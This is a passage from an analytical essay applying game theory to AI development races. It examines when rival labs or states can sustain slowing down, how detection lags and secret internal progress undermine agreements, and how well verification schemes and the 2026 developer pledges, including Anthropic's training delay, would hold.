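| From there up to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a joint race with joint pacing. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profit and exposes it to the effective hazard. If the extra growth exceeds the hazard, each firm prefers a joint race, and its rival can't persuade it to pace or punish it enough to deter it. A firm that races from a tie never falls behind, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race. It also earns at least as much, because its rival can at best keep up.

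For the upper cutoff, suppose the rival will race whatever happens. Its progress then hurts the firm's profit at rate β whether or not the firm slows, so β doesn't affect the firm's choice. A leader on the threshold that slows to the pace of safety gives up growth of (1 − g)α, but stays out of danger until its rival overtakes it. When the effective hazard exceeds that growth, slowing is worthwhile even for a brief period of safety, so always racing is no longer the best reply.

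The two cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the range in which the firms need to trust each other is wider when a rival's progress does more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's own full-speed development makes its profit grow at 70% a year, its rival's makes that profit shrink at 50% a year, and safety again advances at half speed. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium at an effective hazard of 10% a year, but racing remains one up to 35% a year, so a company would hold back while its rival raced only if it thought its business was in serious danger.

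### What it costs a leader to slow down first

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, so both plans are equilibria. With their discount rate of 3, joint pacing from a tie is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit, while joint racing is worth 0.3448.

Now suppose one firm has a small lead. The leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff depends on what the follower does then.

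| What the leader does | What the follower does after catching up | Leader's payoff per unit of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows down, then races | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slows down, then paces | Paces | 0.3699 |

The first two payoffs are in the paper, and the third follows from its formulas. If the follower always races, the leader gets about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, because it gives up its lead for a short period of safety. If the follower joins it in pacing, the leader gains about 7%. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will pace, far below the 87.5% required in our two-developer game. The leader risks so little because it immediately sees what the follower does and can start racing again.

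A larger lead makes the experiment less attractive. By the same arithmetic, a leader on the threshold does better by racing forever than by waiting if its lead exceeds about 0.29, even if it is certain that the follower would then pace. At that lead, it earns about 2.4 times as much as the follower. The pacing plan is still an equilibrium, but under it such a leader doesn't slow down immediately, and neither do two tied firms that are already far above the safety threshold. If firms wait too long to start pacing, it may no longer be in their interest.

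### When the threat of racing is enough

Under the pacing plan, a firm that breaks away from a tie gains no lasting advantage, because its rival immediately speeds up to match it. If the two firms are still close enough to the threshold, they then pause until safety catches up and return to pacing. Unlike the trigger strategy, this response already includes forgiveness.

Fudenberg and Koh also ask when a trigger strategy can sustain pacing. Their Proposition 3 allows a wide range of profit functions, but requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α. Below that ceiling, each firm would carry out the threat to race if it expected the other to, and no equilibrium is worse for either firm than a permanent race. Permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is then a subgame-perfect outcome exactly when

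value of joint pacing ≥ value of joint racing

for each firm and at every level of capability they would reach. With the exponential profits above, this is the same as the lower cutoff.

Unlike cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this condition doesn't separately require patience, because a firm that breaks the agreement has no time to profit before its rival responds. (Hidden progress would give it that time, as the next section explains.) But the condition has to hold for both firms at every point on the path. If one firm expected a future product to be so profitable that it would then prefer to race, permanent pacing would not be an equilibrium outcome even today.

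Patience still matters when the hazard grows as a race goes on. A patient firm gives more weight to the high hazards it would face later, which raises the effective hazard and favors pacing. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

Faster safety progress also favors pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets firms that pace grow faster, which reduces the extra profit from racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Safety research could therefore partly substitute for an agreement, but it can't always replace one entirely. If the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and slowly enough, racing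 remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Firms that cooperate don't necessarily cooperate on safety. If profits grow fast enough, both firms can do better by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each tolerates the other's risky turn because its own will follow. In the model, a disaster matters only as lost profit, so an arrangement that suits both firms may still be too dangerous for everyone else.

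### When rivals can't respond

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less hopeful, concluding that a voluntary pledge to move at a common slow pace would not hold. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

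When the labs choose independently, they spend 50% and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would spend 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. But any lab could then gain by speeding up alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Gan explains the gap by calculating how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points. Of the extra 8 points, 0.5 arise because the lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates for the industry, and 7.5 because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the commercial prize.

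These labs differ from Fudenberg and Koh's firms in two ways. Each lab chooses one share for the whole period, so its rivals can't respond by speeding up if it breaks the pledge. Each lab's research also creates only a third of the danger. A lab that speeds up therefore gets ahead while adding only part of the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up gets no lasting lead and pushes the whole industry past the safety threshold.

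Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each had to publish its capability findings immediately, because then no lab could get ahead. In both models, restraint can survive if racing brings no lead.

Gan's figures don't measure how strong the temptation is in practice. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the speed assumed there. At that strength, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. With competition half as strong, the labs would take 29 months and face a 49% chance of catastrophe, still far from the common rule.

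### Does it help to have fewer firms?

In Gan's model, two labs would take about 28 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four would take under 15 months and have an 81% chance. Adding a lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and makes each lab responsible for a smaller share of the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect when firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that can do little to prevent a disaster therefore won't hold back just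 because it fears one.

In the same model, though, a firm can benefit from moving first. If it can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In our prisoner's dilemma, a rival would exploit such a commitment. Gan's model falls in between. At his main settings, rivals don't react to a small slowdown and only partly follow a large one, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. With a smaller commercial prize, rivals would respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

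But Polborn (2025) found that additional players make a dangerous competition less reckless, and that the step that matters most is from one competitor to two. A merger between developers would therefore be more likely to improve safety if it left only one, though that raises other problems. How each firm behaves can also depend on how a model adds up risk. When Gan assumes that each new lab adds its own fixed hazard, instead of sharing a fixed total, individual labs may slow down as more enter, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

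### When one developer is behind

Most of these models are simplest when the developers are equally advanced. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with the settings in the first row of the earlier table, a state with a 95% chance of winning if both go at the same pace will pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and racing adds danger. The state behind keeps racing unless a catastrophe is at least about 3.9 times as bad as winning is good, because racing is its only real chance of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader far ahead may instead be the one that refuses to wait, because it earns more at every moment by extending its lead. Roussel and colleagues' leader cares only about who finishes first and how safely.

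In Stafford and Trager's pact, mentioned earlier, the leader shares discoveries in exchange for the laggard's restraint because money wouldn't work. If the leader paid over time, it would stop once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to catch up. The laggard can foresee this and refuses the deal. A single payment in advance fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

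Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only 9 have, although Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also played a part. A similar exchange would be harder for an AI leader to arrange if the discoveries that made its products useful also helped a rival build the dangerous system.

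### Do developers feel the disaster, and do they agree about it?

A disaster can deter a developer only if it takes away something the developer would otherwise keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits until a disaster happens, so even the firm that is behind has a reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that the winner takes nearly everything. It concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even when the risk is existential, and that competitors always deploy AGI too early. If coming second already means losing almost everything, a disaster adds little to the loss. The conclusions differ largely because the two papers make different assumptions about whether a developer in second place still has a viable business or has lost permanently.

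Developers might also care about harm to society, not only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make it easier to sustain pacing and harder to sustain racing. A model of pure profit also leaves out that the leaders of AI companies and their families would be among the victims of a global catastrophe.

The models also assume that everyone knows how dangerous racing is. Abraham and colleagues give all countries the same view of the risks, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of a catastrophe as an objective fact. With Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, disagreement about the risks can prevent joint pacing. If A puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.4, both value joint pacing at 0.4, but A values a joint race at 0.345 and B values it at 0.417. B therefore races, and A's best reply is to race too. Pacing holds only if each developer's estimate is above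 the lower cutoff of 0.5, so it fails here even though the average estimate is 0.65.

In Polborn's model, too, only the most reckless player determines whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium. An agreement among AI developers would then have to suit whichever developer worried least about disaster. It is hard to tell from public statements how much the developers differ. Amodei and Musk have given figures, but according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible". Both answers are too vague to show which side of the cutoff either man is on.

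## How do slow detection and distrust change the answer?

With the trigger strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a breach pays for only one round, because the rival sees it and races from the next round on. Suppose instead that the rival takes k rounds to find out. The cheat then gets 10 in each of those rounds and 7 in every later one. Averaged over time with the discount factor δ, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

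9 ≥ 10(1 − δᵏ) + 7δᵏ,

which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 1/3. At a δ of 0.9, the left side is 0.349 after ten rounds and 0.314 after eleven, so the agreement survives a detection lag of up to ten rounds.

The limit is as high as ten rounds because the cheat never gets far ahead in this example. It earns 1 more per round while it races in secret, and once its rival finds out, the two race as equals. If each secret round also gives the cheat a 10% chance of a lead that the rival can never close, the condition becomes (0.9 × 0.9)ᵏ ≥ 1/3, which allows only five rounds. The calculation also assumes that the rival can't detect the cheating from its own poor results.

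### When a rival can't see that you have stopped

When detection is slow, developers can miss a rival's restraint as well as its cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it already has, although its rival's further progress reduces those earnings. The danger continues until both firms have stopped.

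If the firms see each other stop instantly and their rationality is common knowledge, no equilibrium takes the technology past a certain ceiling. This is the level at which the hazard of disaster catches up with the rate at which a firm's own progress makes its profit grow, if its rival stays at the same level. The argument works backward:

1. At the ceiling, a firm whose rival has already stopped will stop too, because further progress would cost it more in danger than it would add in profit.
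2. A firm that stops at the ceiling therefore knows that its rival will see this and stop immediately.
3. Either firm can end the race in this way. Going on would be worse for it even if its rival stayed frozen, so neither goes past the ceiling.

There is also a floor. Competition always takes the technology at least as far as a single firm without rivals would.

Now suppose that news of a stop reaches the rival at a random time, at rate ω, so that the average lag is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground to a rival that is still racing, and the danger continues. To see when stopping first is worthwhile, use the exponential profits from the previous section, with growth α from a firm's own progress and shrinkage β from its rival's. Let the hazard λ be constant and greater than α, so that both firms would like to stop together at once. With a discount rate of r, each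 unit of current profit is worth

- 1/(r + λ − α + β) if both firms race forever, and
- (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω) if a firm stops now and its rival stops on hearing the news.

In the second expression, 1/r is the value of a safe profit that lasts forever, and the firm gets it at rate ω. Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling terms leaves ω(λ − α + β)/r = α, so the cutoff detection rate is

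ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

Fudenberg and Koh's example has r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives a threshold rate of 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, a firm can't gain by stopping first against a rival that races until it learns of the stop. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, even though it makes disaster certain. Stopping together also remains an equilibrium.

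A lag of 15 is very long, because a race with a hazard of 1 lasts only one unit of time on average before disaster. At the cutoff, a firm that stops first has a 1-in-16 chance that its rival will learn it has stopped before a disaster. It's willing to take that chance because a safe industry is worth 10 times current profit and an endless race only about 1.18 times. With a hazard of 0.6, the average lag would have to be below 7.

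When news travels faster than the cutoff rate, every equilibrium in this example has at least one firm stopping in finite time. Each firm would still rather stop second, so both may continue past the ceiling for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average lag.

### If the rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that if it stopped, its rival would stop too after learning of it. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. A firm might refuse to stop because its leaders don't believe in the danger or its investors won't allow it. Let p be the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

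The firms can agree on a date and both stop then without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows once it learns of this. In both cases, a firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74, compared with 1.18 from racing.

Fast detection makes it harder for firms to stop together on an agreed date, but easier for one firm to stop first. A firm that has agreed to a date may be tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival stopped, and it loses little by waiting if detection is fast. A firm thinking of stopping first worries about how long it will be exposed before its rival responds, and fast detection shortens that time.

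When the average lag is 2 units of time, the paper's formulas give these three regions of trust:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both always race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or both may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Racing forever is no longer a stable plan, because a willing firm would gain by stopping first |

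In the high-trust region, two willing firms can still race forever through bad luck, if each holds out hoping the other will stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the probability of this is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If the firms give each other an even chance of being willing and the average lag is half a unit, the probability is below 1%.

Their example of how faster detection can do harm uses prior odds of 0.09, so a firm thinks there is about an 8.3% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The table shows what one firm gets, per unit of current profit, at three detection speeds. The columns for stopping on the agreed date and waiting for proof assume that a willing rival stops on that date. The column for stopping first assumes that a willing rival races until it hears that the firm has stopped.

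| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

At a lag of 3.3, waiting for proof that its rival has stopped takes so long that a firm does better by stopping on the agreed date. At a lag of 1, each firm does better by waiting, so neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first wouldn't benefit either firm at this lag, so both race until disaster. At a lag of 0.5, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise race forever.

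Stopping together fails once the detection rate exceeds about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only above about 1.79. If time is measured in years, an agreement could work with an average lag of more than 28 months or less than 7, but not in between. A monitoring system meant to support the agreement would therefore make it fail by cutting the lag from three years to one.

This doesn't happen if each firm gives its rival more than about a 12% chance of being willing, because at least one of the two plans then works at every detection speed the model covers. These percentages are low only because the example makes racing almost hopeless and a safe industry very valuable. At an average lag of 1, each firm needs to believe there is at least about an 11% chance that the other is willing, but with a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.3, the same formulas give 58%.

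Stopping first is also unusually disadvantageous in the model because a stop is permanent. A developer that merely paused, like the leader in the previous section's slowdown example, would need less trust to go first.

### Secret progress inside a company

When developers can change speed, the main risk from slow detection is that one of them speeds up in secret. A company usually has more advanced models internally than it has released. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this gap to their model by assuming that each advance becomes visible only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag L. Profits and danger also begin at deployment.

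Suppose both firms have agreed to pace at the safety threshold's speed, g. If one of them races in secret, its rival sees nothing unusual for L units of time and keeps pacing. By the time the first unexpected model comes out, the cheater is ahead by (1 − g)L. The rival then starts racing too, but both firms now move at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

How long a lag the agreement can survive depends on which of the three regions of effective hazard the firms are in:

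- At low risk, no equilibrium sustains pacing, however short the lag.
- At intermediate risk, pacing is an equilibrium if and only if the lag is no longer than some maximum, L*. (This requires the hazard to stay below the upper cutoff however far the firms go.)
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. A firm wouldn't want to race even if its rival kept pacing forever, so there is nothing to deter.

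We can calculate L* using the previous section's invented growth rates (a firm's own racing adds 70% a year, its rival's subtracts 50%, and half speed is safe), a discount rate of 30% a year, and a constant hazard of 15% a year above the threshold. Pacing forever is then worth 5 years of current profit. While a firm races in secret, its profit grows at 70% − 25% = 45% a year. The discount rate and the hazard exactly cancel this growth, so each secret year is worth one year of current profit. The open race that follows is worth 4 years. Cheating is therefore worth L + 4 years of current profit, so the agreement holds if the lag L is at most one year.

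| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 11% | 2 months |
| 12% | 5 months |
| 15% | 1 year |
| 20% | 2.1 years |
| 30% | 6.1 years |
| 35% or more | No limit |

Near the lower cutoff, the result is very sensitive to the developers' estimates of the hazard. Two developers that put the hazard at 12% a year could keep an agreement if they released models within five months, but if their estimates were slightly lower, even a three-month lag would be too long.

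Racing together is an equilibrium at every detection lag and every level of risk in this version of the model. When two firms are tied and one races, the other can't reduce the risk by slowing down, because the racer's technology determines that risk. Better monitoring can make pacing possible, but each firm still has to expect the other to choose it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. An evaluator working inside the firm, such as the research organization METR, could shorten the delay in detecting cheating without making the firm release anything. If undeployed AI systems are already dangerous, secret racing is less attractive than the model implies, since the cheating firm would bear the risk before it earned any extra profit. But the public would also be in danger before anyone outside the firm knew.

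### How likely does a cheat have to be to get caught?

Monitoring can deter breaches even if it doesn't catch every one. Suppose a developer that races secretly in our prisoner's dilemma gets 7 if its rival finds out in time and 10 otherwise. A one-in-three chance of timely discovery lowers the average payoff from cheating to 9, which is also the payoff from keeping the agreement.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this reasoning to two countries that pause frontier development for three years. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race, while a country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. A 32% chance of being caught in time is then enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so the parties might want a much better chance of catching a breach than deterrence requires.

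Deterrence also depends on how much time there is to discover a secret program. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has less to learn from them as it closes the gap. If inspectors find a secret program at rate m per month, and the leader has w months to respond, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so halving the time to respond doubles the detection rate needed.

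The follower's catch-up time shrinks even if everyone keeps the agreement, because both countries go on adding chips during the pause and a secret program that starts later can move faster. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. This makes monitoring more expensive, and in Gan's example, after month 18.9 it costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would rule out the agreement from the start.

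Gan finds that rivals with similar abilities have less time, which is discouraging for frontier companies that are only months apart. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't depend on the leader's ideas, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Between exact equals, a developer that cheats by running a secret program takes the lead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a decisive advantage requires a 12-month lead, cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If six months is enough, cooperation is never possible at Gan's baseline monitoring cost.

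A country that discovers a breach must also be willing to start racing again. In the main example, its payoff is 1 if it races and 0.6 if it waits, so its threat to race is credible. But Gan also tries a scenario in which a race from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate a breach by the follower than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter one. After about six months of safety research, a race is less deadly and the threat becomes credible. The agreement can then last until month 10.4, when the time to respond becomes too short.

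Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs to illustrate the argument, so the dates aren't forecasts. They also depend on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that secretly advanced for the whole three-year pause would pass the level at which the leader paused, but the leader would still be the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little from the breach.

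### What could inspectors see?

Verifying an agreement between governments takes more than technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes between the rules, the institutions that apply them and the technical mechanisms that check compliance, such as chip tracking and on-site inspections. It analyzes whether the mechanisms are technically feasible, but not the legal, commercial and political obstacles to using them.

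*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking whether anyone is doing forbidden research. They include protected channels for whistleblowers, AI systems that review a company's code, and full-time auditors inside the most advanced companies. The auditors have a precedent in the resident inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher warns that some measures aren't ready to use and that others may prove undesirable.

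A resident auditor could report a large unplanned training run within days, which would be quick enough for any of the models above. Small experiments are much harder to find. According to an earlier analysis that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the technical innovations behind two leading AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

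Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so developers eventually have to test them on more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. But a developer could save up promising ideas during a slowdown and test them all when it decided to race. Like the growing stock of chips in Gan's model, these saved ideas would leave its rivals less time to respond.

AI systems that do research could make monitoring either harder or easier. Human experts who can advance the frontier are rare, so inspectors could keep track of most of them. Monitoring AI systems could be harder because anyone with a copy of such a system can run it in many places. But Scher notes that people have fewer legal and moral objections to close surveillance of an AI system than of a person.

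### Should the chips enforce the agreement?

Chips could also provide evidence of compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips, each with an extra tamper-resistant processor that can prove what computations the chip has run. Countries could use these chips only to verify compliance, and respond to a breach by leaving the agreement. Or they could program the chips to block forbidden computations, under rules that no country could change alone.

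Aarne and Petrie think the agreement would probably be more stable with verification alone than with chips that enforce the rules. If one country breaks a verified agreement, the others can start racing as soon as they find out, because nothing in their chips prevents them. If the chips enforce the rules and one country secretly learns to disable the enforcement, its rivals remain restricted while it pulls ahead.

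They support this with a model in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A side that breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability q, if there is no catastrophe. It has no reason to cheat when

U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × q < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds only if q, the defector's chance of winning the race, is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps q close to one half, because both sides then start the race at nearly the same time. If winning is worth 2, q must be below 0.56, and even a small head start could make defecting worthwhile. If winning is worth 1.5, a country that already has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement would refuse to sign unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

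Aarne and Petrie warn that verification without enforcement would be "unstable and dangerous" if a brief breach could be decisive. If verification were nearly instant, a cheater would have to win or do catastrophic damage within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. A longer delay in detection would make this easier. A verified agreement could also collapse suddenly, since both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

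Even a small breach could do lasting damage to trust. If inspectors found one secret data center, the other side would wonder how many they had missed. A country might also claim to have lost some chips, and its rival couldn't tell whether this was true. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, or that licensed chips could stop working when they went missing. Either measure would give the other side some reason to stay in the agreement while it decided whether to believe the explanation.

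## Do the pledges AI developers made in 2026 enforce themselves?

A pledge without an enforcer holds only if a developer prefers to keep it when the others keep theirs. Rivals also need to see whether the developer keeps it, and to have some response if it doesn't. A pledge that depends on what others do can give them a reason to join, which an unconditional promise of restraint can't do in a prisoner's dilemma. The main pledges of 2026 compare as follows:

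| Pledge | Can rivals see whether it holds? | Is keeping it a best reply if others keep theirs? | What would follow a breach? | Does it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause alone (dropped in February) | Partly, from releases | Only if rivals hold back too or the danger is extreme | Criticism | No |
| Anthropic's offer to slow down if others do (June) | Only with better verification | Yes, if the offer is sincere | Others would speed up again | Yes, on every frontier developer |
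| Evaluators working inside the company (September) | Yes, through the evaluators | Yes, since they cost little speed | The evaluators could report it | No |
| Leaders' endorsements of a slower pace (September) | No, since nobody set a pace | Unclear | Criticism, perhaps regulation | In practice, yes |
| Outside auditors under the White House Accord (September) | Yes | Yes, since they cost little speed | Friction with the government | No |
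| Anthropic's training delay (November) | Only through insiders | Anthropic didn't wait for others | Lost trust | No |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits (November) | Partly, from published figures | Probably, but developers could race in other ways | Rivals could drop their own limits | Yes |

A pledge that doesn't enforce itself can still change what rivals expect. The size of the change depends on how much more likely developers that plan restraint are to make the pledge than developers that plan to race. In the two-developer game, a rival that starts at even odds that the other developer will show restraint has to reach odds of 7 to 1. It therefore needs evidence that a developer planning restraint is seven times as likely to produce as one planning to race. When Charness's senders chose their action before writing, those who had chosen restraint were only about 1.5 times as likely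 to say they had chosen it as those who had chosen to race.

### Steps a company takes alone

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which didn't depend on what its rivals did. Critics still held this against the company in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

In both of our main tables, a developer whose rival races gets 0 if it restrains and 7 if it races. It will therefore want to break a promise to pause alone, unless the danger is so great that it would pause no matter what others did. Such a promise can still be useful in the two-developer game, where a rival that is sure of it will restrain too. But the rival has to believe that the developer can't change its mind, and Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. Rivals have seen it do so once, so they have reason to discount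 its next unconditional promise. They also have a clearer idea of its best replies, since a company that won't pause alone might still pause with others.

Amodei made a different kind of unilateral promise in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators had started work by November, according to his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

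This promise comes close to enforcing itself, mainly because hosting evaluators doesn't slow a developer down. A developer that hosts them won't fall behind, even if no other developer hosts them. Hosting evaluators is also a better signal of a developer's intentions than signing a pledge, because a developer that planned to race in secret would have more to fear from evaluators in its offices than one that planned to keep its word.

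### What a six-week delay tells rivals

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

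The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so only part of its development slows. The two assessments needn't conflict, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between companies. A product that comes out six weeks late can lose customers even if the technology as a whole arrives almost on time.

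The delay's commercial cost matters more to a rival trying to predict Anthropic's behavior. A company determined to race might also have announced the delay for good publicity if it lost almost nothing by waiting, but it would have been much less likely to do so if waiting meant giving up a large share of a lead. Even then, the delay would be evidence only that Anthropic was willing to wait six weeks once, and rivals would have to guess how it would act when more was at stake.

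They would also have to believe that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. A third expected Amodei to be honest for now, because faking a pause would lose trust for very little gain, but was less sure what he would do if superintelligence were only months away. A good reputation is worth less when there is little time left to use it, as in the last round of a repeated game.

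Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. If it did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland projects that full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, generously assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. These waiting periods slow development more than the postponed training run does, but they would be even harder for outsiders to observe, because they concern only how a company uses a model internally.

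### Offers that depend on everyone else

The Anthropic Institute offered to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did so, but its conditions were demanding. It required that several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries" stop under the same conditions, and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The parties would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

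If Anthropic's offer is sincere, keeping it is a best reply. In a game between two developers, the other could also start the pact by visibly slowing down first. But Anthropic's condition covers every developer at or near the frontier, so neither OpenAI alone nor all the American companies together could meet it. If every company made the same offer and waited for the rest, they would all keep racing without breaking a promise.

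A developer can be very worried about AI and still refuse to stop first. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly itself and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Such a developer would expect stopping alone to make things worse. Felstead notes that each lab might think itself more careful than its competitors, so they may all reason this way. But if they thought a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, each would prefer it to racing, so their confidence in themselves doesn't rule out an agreement.

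In November, Amodei wrote that he still thought "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it down. A rival that reads this alongside the June offer has less reason to expect a full pause from Anthropic, even if the offer's conditions were met. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the offer depended on verification and covered slowing down as well as pausing.

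### What 1,171 employees made public

When *Pacing the Frontier* was published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. The statement doesn't commit anybody to restraint, so nobody can break it. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, and wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

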